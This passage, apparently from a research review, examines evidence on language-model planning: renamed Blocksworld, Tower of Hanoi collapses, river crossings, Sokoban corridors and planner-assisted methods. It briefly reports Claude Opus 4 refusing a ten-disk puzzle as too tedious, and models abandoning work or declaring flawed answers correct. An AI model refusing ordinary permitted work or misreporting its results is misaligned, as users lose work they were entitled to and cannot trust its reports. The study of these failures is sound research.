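If renaming adds a second task, it should make the problems harder for people too. The existing human data can't show whether it does, because they cover only plain Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues report that 39 of 50 people produced a valid plan, and that 35 of those 39 plans were as short as possible. The participants had some help, since they practised on an example first, entered their plans by choosing actions from a list, and earned a bonus for a valid plan.

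All 11 people who failed included an illegal action in their plans. In a second group without assistance, 39 of 49 people succeeded. About one person in five therefore fails on these problems, but we don't conclude from this that people can't plan.

None of the studies discussed here reports how people do on the obfuscated version. Related evidence suggests they would do worse. In experiments in the 1980s, Herbert Simon and colleagues found that people took far longer on some disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, than on others with the same structure. A useful human baseline for obfuscated Blocksworld would test people with and without pen and paper. If they did badly in their heads and well on paper, a low score from a model told to give only the actions would be weak evidence about its ability to plan.

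### Changing the names a few at a time

Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless ones. They wrote the prompt in PDDL, included no solved example, and told the model to reason through the states. Qwen solved 27 problems with the original names, 25 with a quarter of them replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them.

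This comparison is cleaner than PlanBench's because the problems and the format stay the same. The fall from 27 to 16 is unlikely to be chance, but 40 problems are too few to show the shape of the decline. A gradual decline fits both readings, since each new name removes a familiar cue and adds something to look up.

Qwen's success on 16 problems with every name replaced is harder to explain as recall, but those problems may have been very easy. The 40 problems came from a pool in which half needed four actions or fewer, and about one in eight had a goal that was already met at the start. Qwen's failures came from malformed actions and actions that were illegal at that point in the plan.

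Some failures give clearer evidence of recall. Huang and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on obfuscated problems, and it answered with actions from its training, as the critics would expect. But because its training was narrow, this result is weak evidence about other models.

### Random words and misleading words

Obadinma and Zhu tested four 2025 reasoning models on plain Blocksworld, versions with random English words, and versions with words chosen to mislead. The prompts contained no solved examples, and each model had one attempt at each of 250 problems per version.

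| Blocksworld (% solved) | Plain | Random words | Words chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91 | 28 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93 | 21 | 12 |

R1's results support the second-task reading, because deceptive words lowered its accuracy much more than random words did, though both were unfamiliar in this role. The other three models lost most of their accuracy with random words alone. A less carefully chosen set of deceptive words was no harder than random words for R1, and easier than random words for the other models. So a word can be hard to use for reasons other than its usual meaning.

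Random strings may be harder for models than misleading words. In the Arizona group's tests, both o1-preview and R1 did worse with random strings, although the strings came with a change of format. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) notes that anonymised names change how the text splits into tokens, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with meaning. That study also gave each problem its own new names, which stopped its fine-tuned model from carrying names over between problems. It could not separate the effect of changing names for each problem from the loss of meaning.

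R1's output was also more than twice as long, on average, when the words were misleading as on plain problems, which suggests that it was doing extra work. In one failed attempt, it wrote that its plan might be wrong but submitted it anyway, citing "the complexity and time". The objects in that problem had long compound names that shared parts, so R1 may have had trouble telling them apart.

R1 solved 33 per cent of the problems with misleading words in one attempt, and 76 per cent when it had up to three attempts and was told whenever a plan had failed. Three independent attempts, each with a 33 per cent chance of success, would solve about 70 per cent, so most of the gain could come from the extra attempts. o4-mini's score rose only from 40 to 44 per cent under the same conditions, which suggests that it kept failing on the same problems.

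### Translating the words first

Obadinma and Zhu also tested whether the models could work out what the misleading words stood for. They asked each model to guess the everyday meaning of every name from the rules, rewrote the problems using its guesses, and had it plan again. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged how many guesses matched the function of the original name.

This worked well on a simple task in which an agent walks to an object on a grid. o4-mini recovered 82 per cent of the meanings, and its success rate rose from 60 to 98 per cent. R1 showed the same pattern. The results were weaker on Blocksworld.

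| Blocksworld, words chosen to mislead | Solved before translation (%) | Solved after translation (%) | Meanings recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 33 | 55 | 53 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 64 | 49 |

Even these recovery rates are inflated, because the judge rated 30 per cent of the misleading words in R1's problems as matches before any translation. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that the models understood the renamed domains but reasoned badly in them. The results on the grid task support this, but on Blocksworld R1 recovered only about half of the meanings. After translation it scored 55 per cent, almost the same as with random words, so translating may have removed the misleading associations without restoring much of the original meaning.

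GPT-4 gained little even from the Arizona group's complete and correct dictionary, whereas R1 gained 22 percentage points from its own half-correct guesses. R1 is a stronger model, but its task was also easier. It planned in a fresh prompt that already contained the translated words, while GPT-4 had to translate and plan in one answer.

R1's recovery fits both readings, because translation makes the second task easier but also brings back the familiar words that a model relying on recall would need. A better test would translate the problems into a clear story that has nothing to do with blocks and is unlikely to be in the training data. If scores still recovered, clear wording would be enough to produce the recovery, and recall of block-stacking text could not explain it.

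### Domains that Gemini recognised

Altered names don't always hide a domain. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote while solving the obfuscated competition tasks, in which every name was a random string. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. In Sokoban, for example, it wrote that the rules described pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

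With altered names, Gemini solved 134 tasks in the four domains it did not recognise, down from 141. It lost 4 in Childsnack and 1 each in Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. If it had been relying on recall, it should have lost far more, because it had neither familiar names nor a known puzzle to draw on. It may have used knowledge of a domain without naming it in its reasoning, but this is still the best evidence that a language model can plan without familiar names.

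Gemini also lost 7 tasks overall in the four domains it did recognise. The other models' results suggest that recognition helped, though Gemini's loss alone could mean it didn't. The table groups the domains by whether Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised them and gives the number of tasks solved, out of 180 in each group, before and after obfuscation.

| Tasks solved | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
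|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 → 56 | 98 → 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |

R1 lost 76 per cent of its successes in the first group and 24 per cent in the second. GPT-5 lost 41 and 17 per cent. Blocksworld and Sokoban are famous puzzles, so R1 and GPT-5 may have relied on the ordinary names to recall what they had learned about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have avoided the same loss by recognising the puzzles despite the altered names.

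The second-task reading can also explain the pattern. Childsnack and Spanner plans repeat a few simple steps, while in Sokoban and Floortile a careless move can ruin the rest of the plan, so a mix-up over names may do more harm. These results fit both explanations. A tester could separate them by inventing new domains as hard as Sokoban and measuring whether renaming hurts performance as much there.

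Recall tied to familiar names explains little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. R1 and GPT-5 probably depended more on those names, but they also solved many tasks without them. GPT-4's near-total failure could mean that it relied on recall, or that it could not handle two tasks in one short answer.

### Letting software keep track of the names

If models fail because they have trouble keeping track of names, they should fail less often when they don't have to track them throughout the plan. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had models write Python programs that solve any problem in a given domain. One program for Blocksworld can handle hundreds of blocks, and the computer does all the tracking.

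They called R1 and two Gemini Flash models ten times each per domain and type of program, kept the program that did best on ten small problems, and tested it on 90 larger ones. In a second round, they replaced every name in the PDDL with a short code, so that "at dog kitchen" became "p2 o1 o3".

Programs that chose the next action directly solved all 90 problems in six of the ten domains when given ordinary names. With codes, they still solved all 90 in three domains (Ferry, Miconic and Spanner) but did significantly worse in Blocksworld and Satellite. Other programs scored how promising each state was and left the choice of actions to a search algorithm. These did better with codes than with ordinary names in three domains and worse in two, counting only differences of at least three problems.

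Chen and colleagues saw this as a challenge to the idea that language models depend on the meaning of words and on memorised solutions. Their results show that a model can write a working planning program from meaningless symbols, but only one of its many attempts had to work. The symbols were also short, orderly codes, which are much easier to handle than 16-character strings. The models may also have recognised well-known domains from their structure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

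Translation into PDDL gives a similar result. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* that models did far worse on renamed Blocksworld when they wrote the plan themselves, but held up when they only had to describe the problem formally for a solver. They took the first result as a sign of some memorisation. Another explanation is that a model has to get each rule right only once when writing a formal description, but has to apply the rules at every step when writing a plan.

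In the same study, adding a one-sentence constraint without changing any names often halved the models' success rate. One example is a rule that moving the red block requires moving the yellow one next. An extra demand can therefore lower scores sharply on its own, although a new constraint also makes a remembered plan less likely to work.

### Is planning one ability?

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, from July 2026, challenges the assumption in both readings that planning is a single ability that a model either has or lacks. It analysed answers to 1,040 questions from *ACPBench Hard*. The models came from three open-weight families and had up to 27 billion parameters. They answered directly, with written reasoning, or with files for keeping notes.

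The study compared statistical models with one to four underlying abilities. In the version it preferred, the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, a model can't make up for weakness in one ability with strength in the other.

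The first ability, "operational reasoning", is working out whether an action is legal and what state it leads to. The second, "structural enumeration", is working out which facts can ever become true from a given state and which must become true at some point in every plan. Larger models and written reasoning improved the first but barely changed the second.

The statistical case for exactly two abilities is weaker than the paper suggests. Adding a second ability improved predictions of unseen answers only from 84.7 to 86.1 per cent. The paper also relies on BIC, a measure that penalises extra complexity more heavily as the sample grows. The published values imply a sample size of nine, and with ten or more, BIC would have favoured a single ability.

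An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B gives more direct support. On questions about which facts are reachable, the model scored 56.9 per cent with written reasoning and 70.0 per cent when the prompt listed all the reachable facts. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35.4 per cent. So it could use the list much better than it could make one. But the lists did not help with questions about which facts every plan must pass through, although the study treats both kinds of question as tests of the same ability.

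The study also found signs that the models contained information they did not use in their answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the models' own judgements. On questions about the state after an action, the probe was right and the model wrong in 45 per cent of cases. Some of the probe's success may come from its own training, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the relevant information.

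Blocksworld requires little of the second ability, because clearing the stacks first always works. Sokoban requires much more of it, because a player has to foresee which pushes will leave a box stuck for good. A failure on obfuscated Blocksworld therefore mainly suggests trouble with applying the rules or with finding that one method. The study did not alter any names, so it can't show which ability renaming impairs. If renaming mainly impairs the first ability, more written reasoning should help, and reasoning models have made large gains on the obfuscated problems.

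## Did failures on other planning puzzles hold up?

By June 2025, reasoning models solved nearly all of PlanBench's plain problems. That month, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that such models still failed completely once a puzzle became large enough. It concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". Newspapers covered the paper widely, and rebuttals appeared within days. Problems with the tests turned out to cause some of the failures, but the best-known failure has held up against the replies so far.

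### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
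| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Merge two stacks of blocks into one, in an interleaved order | Grows roughly in line with n |

Their Blocks World has only three places to put a block, so a solver can't start by spreading all the blocks out on the table, as it can in PlanBench's version.

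Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its counterpart without reasoning. They picked these because they could read the models' reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model gave 25 answers per puzzle, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator executed the moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

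On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Every model scored zero beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models solved more than half of the puzzles that needed about 100 moves (seven disks need 127). R1's accuracy fell to 18.2 per cent with eight disks and to zero with nine.

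The models reasoned more as the puzzles got larger, until accuracy was close to zero. They then reasoned less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. The drop in reasoning was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning.

### Giving the models the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues then put a method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, as pseudocode. To move n disks, the method moves n − 1 of them to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it. The models only had to carry out this method, but they failed at about the same numbers of disks as before. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble executing steps as well as finding a solution.

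That conclusion is reasonable, but the prompt was a weaker attempt at elicitation than it looks. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reran part of the experiment and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the correct algorithm unasked on large puzzles, so the pseudocode gave the model an algorithm it could already produce. The algorithm is also awkward to follow by hand, because a solver with ten disks has to remember up to ten unfinished stages at once.

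A simpler rule needs only the current position. On every odd-numbered move, the solver shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Apple's prompt did not include this rule. It also did not work through a full example of the algorithm, which the far more successful "universal algorithm" prompt for Blocksworld did.

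In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that giving the model an algorithm didn't help with Checker Jumping either. But the algorithm, supplied as pseudocode, tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. Writing out such a search can take far more text than the solution itself.

### Were the answers too long to write?

The most common objection was that the models had run out of tokens. A move such as [1, 0, 2], which moves disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2, takes about ten tokens to write. A model might also list the contents of all three pegs after every move while reasoning, for a total of very roughly 70 tokens per move.

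| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer alone | Tokens with every position written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 8,890 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 17,850 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 35,770 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 71,610 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 286,650 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 573,370 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 2,293,690 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could write out the answer for 13 or more disks, or record every position for ten or more. An eight-disk answer, even with full working, takes less than a third of that limit. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus accepted the token-limit objection for 12 disks but said it could not explain failures at eight. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens in which no answer was cut off.

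A model can also stop early without reaching any limit. In Chan's rerun, from nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it. Claude Opus 4 called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone" and refused to do it. Stopping early explains the shrinking amount of reasoning more simply than a fundamental limit does. An obvious test would have been a prompt that insisted on working through every move. But the behaviour began at nine disks in Chan's test, so it doesn't explain the errors at eight.

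*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. Gemini had ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, and it wrote less per request on the puzzles it could not solve, although every request called for a short answer. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did even worse and began to struggle at four disks. The two copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

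This is good evidence that the length of a single answer was not the main problem. It is weaker evidence about whether splitting the task helped, because Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared Gemini's scores with scores for Claude and R1 that they had estimated from Apple's graphs. They do not report how Gemini did with the whole puzzle in one request. Splitting the task also doesn't reduce the number of moves, so an eight-disk puzzle still takes at least 255, and the model can get any of them wrong.

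### A cliff made of small errors

As with GPT-4's towers of blocks, occasional independent errors could produce most of R1's collapse. Its score of 18.2 per cent over 255 moves would then imply that it got 99.3 per cent of individual moves right. The same accuracy would give these results at other sizes:

| Disks | Expected success at 99.3 per cent per move |
|---|---|
| 6 | 66% |
| 7 | 43% |
| 8 | 18% |
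| 9 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

A model with a 3 per cent success rate would get all 25 answers wrong about two times in five, so R1's fall to zero at nine disks doesn't require a new kind of failure. Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so a constant error rate per move produces a sharp drop when success is plotted against the number of disks.

Some of Apple's evidence doesn't fit a constant error rate. Shojaee and colleagues found that models sometimes made their first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. At a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same move regardless of puzzle size. The difference would make sense if the models worked carefully through smaller puzzles but dashed off a list for larger ones, as Claude did in Chan's rerun.

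*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a mistake, although from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, with its reasoning turned off. Given seven disks, Qwen made 22 correct moves and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued making illegal moves until move 63, where its output stated that all the disks had arrived. A six-disk puzzle takes exactly 63 moves, so Qwen may have reproduced a memorised length for the wrong puzzle.

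Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 at temperature zero to check whether random sampling had caused the errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, it failed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with sampling. In Blocks World, it failed from four blocks upward. With sampling, it had solved 44.1 per cent of attempts at four blocks, and its success rate did not drop to zero until 30. The paper describes sampling as delaying the collapse "slightly", which fits the Tower of Hanoi but not Blocks World. Each size had a single starting position, and temperature zero gives more or less the same answer every time, so one bad answer could have set the apparent limit at four blocks.

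### River crossings that nobody can make

River Crossing had a more basic fault, in that some of its puzzles were impossible. A boat for two people can get up to three pairs across the river, a boat for three can get up to five across, and a boat for four or more can handle any number. The original experiments kept the boat at three as the number of pairs rose past five, so the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, and the models scored zero on all of them.

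A simulator that checks moves can't reveal this kind of mistake, because it rejects wrong answers to solvable and unsolvable puzzles alike. Running an ordinary search program on the puzzles beforehand would have revealed it by finding no solution for six pairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 crossings. It typically made an illegal crossing by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few worked examples with more than two pairs. Their transcript of a two-pair puzzle points to another cause. Claude wrote that it found the rule about actors and agents unclear, saw violations where there were none, missed a real one, and declared its answer correct. The paper reports no attempt to reword the rule or to show examples of allowed and forbidden groups, though either would have been easy.

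Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles only, using Apple's prompts with minor changes. Gemini had little difficulty with puzzles that had a boat for two, including the three-pair puzzle that Claude had failed. It also solved puzzles with a boat for four and as many as 100 pairs. It did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

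The success with 100 pairs is weak evidence of planning ability. In a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. Each actor always stays with the right agent, so the solver needn't look ahead. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three test planning much better because they have very few safe routes. Gemini's success with many pairs shows that it could follow a simple pattern for nearly 200 steps, although it failed on the Tower of Hanoi at a similar length.

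### A rebuttal full of errors

Many readers first met these objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment in which C. Opus and Alex Lawsen blamed the collapse on token limits and impossible puzzles. "C. Opus" was Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and Lawsen worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. The comment spread quickly as a refutation of Apple's paper. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said it had been a joke filled with errors.

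The most serious error was in the estimate of length. Opus and Lawsen assumed that a model had to write the full list of moves again at every step, so that n disks would take about 5(2ⁿ − 1)² tokens. For seven disks that is 80,645 tokens, well over the 64,000 limit. But seven disks take 127 moves, and models had scored above 50 per cent on puzzles of about that length. The comment also misapplied its own formula, which allows at most six disks within 64,000 tokens, not the "7–8" it gave. A corrected version assumes ten tokens per move, which allows 12 or 13 disks, and accepts that the collapse came well below that number.

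Opus and Lawsen were right that some of the river crossings were impossible, but they gave no example to support their claim that models had lost marks for correctly recognising them as unsolvable. The models may not have recognised them, since o1-preview had failed to recognise most impossible Blocksworld problems.

They also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of listing the moves. They reported very high accuracy, though they said they had run too few trials for a firm result. Writing a program avoids the length problem, but it doesn't test whether a model can keep track of 255 moves.

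In their revised Apple paper, Shojaee and colleagues leave out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs, but keep their main conclusion. The corrections do not affect the Tower of Hanoi failures at eight and nine disks, but they remove much of the evidence from River Crossing, which had looked like the models' worst puzzle.

### A box in a corridor

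Another claim of a fundamental limit came in January 2026, based on a much simpler puzzle. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced the box-pushing game Sokoban to a straight corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other, and a single box between them. The only solution is to keep walking in the same direction, so a correct answer repeats one word the right number of times.

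Monti and colleagues varied the length of the corridor from 5 to 100 squares and drew each corridor in four orientations. R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b (an open-weight OpenAI model) each tried every map eight times, after seeing one solved example. Accuracy declined steadily once a solution took more than about 25 moves. They say this suggests "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

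Their own analysis gives a better explanation, that the models miscounted the squares. A corridor with one possible direction requires no planning, but the answer has to contain exactly the right number of steps. A small chance of losing count at each square produces the same kind of decline as in the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5-mini also did unusually well at lengths around 50, which would be strange if it could only plan 25 or 30 moves ahead.

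A test with an external planner supports this explanation. Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini access to a classical planner and a correct PDDL description of Sokoban's rules, so that it only had to describe the particular map. Its accuracy improved modestly. Most of its descriptions were valid PDDL, but many gave the corridor the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle from the one intended. GPT-5-mini struggled most with vertical corridors, where each square is on a new line of text.

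Numbering the rows and columns might have removed much of the difficulty. Monti and colleagues suggested this but left it for later work. Stating the length of the corridor in the prompt would separate counting from planning more clearly.

Each answer had a cap of 32,768 tokens, and a solution of 100 moves takes only a few hundred. But in long corridors the models often repeated the same step or thought until they hit the cap, whereas the models in Apple's study had cut their reasoning short. A higher cap would probably not have fixed these repetitive answers, so reaching a limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure.

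Ordinary Sokoban is a much better test of looking ahead. According to Monti and colleagues, earlier work by the Arizona group found that o1-preview solved only about 10 to 12 per cent of the puzzles, and about 43 per cent with help from outside planning software. On the competition's Sokoban tasks, a different and probably harder set, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a third and the planner Scorpion Maidu only about half, so some of the difficulty lies in the puzzles themselves.

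### Which failures are left

The table sorts these puzzles, along with the main Blocksworld results, by what became of each failure.

| What became of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The test caused it | River crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three; Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks under a limit of 64,000 tokens |
| A better prompt or a tool removed most of it | Plain Blocksworld for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro; 15 disks when the model could answer with a program |
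| It disappeared with another model | Three-pair river crossings, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved; most of the loss from renaming, in Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| It remains in the latest results | Eight or more disks move by move; four or five pairs with a boat for three; long Sokoban corridors; two thirds of the competition's Sokoban tasks |

The amount of elicitation varied widely among the cases in the last row. For the Tower of Hanoi, researchers tried an algorithm, temperature zero, short steps and a pair of cooperating models. None of these attempts combined a full worked example with an outside check on each move, the approach that had helped most with Blocksworld. For the corridor puzzles, researchers tried one basic prompt and one tool.

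The Tower of Hanoi result may also be out of date. The models that failed at eight disks date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and Marcus mentioned a report that OpenAI's larger o3-pro could solve at least one of Apple's puzzles some of the time. He objected that users can't know in advance which model is big enough for which puzzle. GPT-5's longest elevator plan had more steps than the solution for ten disks, so a model can now write a plan as long as the 255-move solution for eight disks without a mistake. None of the studies discussed here has tried the eight-disk puzzle on a model from 2026.

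## How have defenders of model reasoning replied to the planning failures?

Defenders mostly accept the scores but dispute what critics infer from them. Some argue that the tests measured the wrong kind of answer, since a model that writes faulty plans may still describe a problem correctly for a planning program, or write a program that solves it. Defenders have also argued that critics hold models to a standard people don't meet, and that anyone who says a model "cannot" do something has to prove it.

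### Describing the problem to a planner

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, used GPT-4 to translate planning problems instead of solving them. GPT-4 read a problem in English and wrote the PDDL file that lists the problem's objects, starting facts and goal. A person had supplied one example translation and the file that defines the actions. The planner Fast Downward then spent up to 200 seconds searching for a plan, and GPT-4 translated the result into English. The table compares this method with GPT-4 writing the plan itself after seeing a solved example.

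| Valid plans (%), 20 problems per domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | 30 | 90 |
| Floortile (painting a grid) | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers (moving objects between rooms) | 50 | 100 |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25 | 85 |
| Termes (building towers) | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15 | 90 |

Without the example translation, the score with the planner was zero in every domain. One printed answer suggests why. GPT-4's file looked like correct PDDL, but it used the name "empty" where the example uses "arm-empty", and it left out that one block was on the table. The printed prompt didn't specify which names to use. A tester who tried only this prompt could have reported that GPT-4 was unable to translate Blocksworld into PDDL, but adding one example translation would have disproved the claim.

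Liu and colleagues accept that language models "are bad at planning". They compare the external planner to a calculator, a tool that already does reliably what the model does badly. Their results show that GPT-4 could often understand a problem's description even when it couldn't solve the problem.

### Writing a program for a whole domain

Program writing is stronger evidence for the models, because a short program that solves large new problems must contain a working method. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write one Python program per domain. GPT-4 first summarised the domain in words, then proposed a strategy that needed no search, and wrote the code. A script ran the program on training problems and sent any errors back to GPT-4, along with the validator's advice, up to four times.

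The table shows averages over ten runs of 30 test problems each. In the last column, GPT-4 received the error messages, but labels such as "predicate1" and "operator2" replaced the ordinary names.

| Problems solved (%) | Full method | No error messages | No meaningful names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest (a hiker crossing a grid) | 100 | 62 | 11 |
| Delivery (newspapers) | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Gripper (balls between rooms) | 90 | 50 | 10 |
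| Ferry (cars between islands) | 80 | 26 | 0 |
| Heavy (stacking items by weight) | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts along a corridor) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Miconic (elevators in several buildings) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Heavy is the most informative domain because Silver and colleagues invented it for the study, so GPT-4 can't have seen a solution. The training problems had at most ten objects, and the test problems had 100 to 250. PG3, a specialised program-writing method, solved every problem in the other six domains but none in Heavy, because its programs could not express "the heaviest item overall".

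GPT-4 failed in Spanner because its strategy was mistaken. It usually proposed collecting all the spanners and then tightening all the nuts, but the corridor runs one way, so the agent can't go back. Writing programs didn't solve the problem of altered names either, since GPT-4 solved 11 per cent or less of the tasks in every domain without the ordinary names. Chen and colleagues' later models did much better with coded names, as described earlier, so not every model that writes programs has this weakness.

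Some domains, such as Sokoban, have no known simple strategy that solves every problem efficiently. For these domains, a model can instead write a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions separate a state from the goal. A search algorithm then explores the states with the lowest estimates first. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models the PDDL for a domain, two example tasks, and heuristics for two other domains. They generated 25 heuristics per domain, kept the one that did best on training tasks, and tested it on 90 tasks, most of them much larger. In Blocksworld, the training tasks had up to 29 blocks and the test tasks up to 488.

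DeepSeek R1's chosen heuristic for Blocksworld was

h(s) = Σ (1 + 2k),

where the sum runs over the misplaced blocks and k is the number of blocks on top of each. In the three-block problem from the first section, A is misplaced with C on top of it, which adds 3, and B is misplaced with nothing on top, which adds 1. The estimate is 4, although the shortest plan takes six actions. A heuristic can be wrong like this and still point the search in a useful direction.

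Of 720 tasks across eight domains, the search solved 120 with no guidance, 243 with a standard general-purpose heuristic called FF, and 373 with R1's heuristics. In the Floortile domain, R1's heuristics did worse than FF, solving 4 tasks compared with 10. The model calls for all the experiments cost about $7. On a later leaderboard for the same tasks, GPT-5's heuristics solved 450, compared with 448 for Fast Downward Stone Soup, a leading planner written in much faster code.

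The older models on the list matter more for the dispute about 2024. Search guided by GPT-4o's heuristics solved 258 tasks, more than twice as many as unguided search, although GPT-4o had solved only about a third of the plain Blocksworld problems when it wrote the plans itself. GPT-4o could evidently express something useful about reaching goals, even though its own plans did not reliably show it. However, the tasks used ordinary names, so the result does not bear on GPT-4o's score of zero on the obfuscated problems.

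### The model or the combined system?

Critics can credit these successes to the planner, the validator or the search algorithm. Comparing each system with and without one of its parts is a better way to decide what deserves the credit than arguing about it in general.

In *LLM+P*, as in the GPT-5.4 scaffold described earlier, the planner does all the searching, so the successes show only that the model can translate. When a model writes the heuristic, the search algorithm guarantees that every plan is valid, as it would with any heuristic. But R1's code accounts for the rise from 120 solved tasks to 373, because Corrêa and colleagues changed nothing else in the planner. Choosing the best of R1's 25 attempts also contributed, so a single attempt would probably have done worse.

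GPT-4 deserves the most credit for the programs in the Silver study, which run without a planner or further help from a model. The validator's feedback helped GPT-4 correct the programs, but GPT-4's first drafts solved 62 per cent of the Forest problems and half of the Gripper problems. Someone who can write a correct sorting program understands sorting, even if they would make mistakes sorting a thousand cards by hand. Similarly, GPT-4 could sometimes work out a method for a whole domain, whether or not it could carry out that method in a written plan.

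The Arizona critics accept much of this. In their February 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues reject the claim that models can plan with just the right prompt. They also reject as "over-pessimistic" the view that models are good only for translating problems into another format. They recommend a loop they call LLM-Modulo, in which a model proposes plans and outside verifiers check each one and return the errors. The system releases a plan only when it passes. The model can also suggest missing parts of the domain description or help to fill out a vague request.

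If the verifier is sound, such a system never releases a plan that breaks the stated rules. But the rules may be wrong, and the model may never propose a plan that passes. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues cited a score of 82 per cent for this approach on a subset of Blocksworld, which matches the result of the validator-feedback experiment described earlier.

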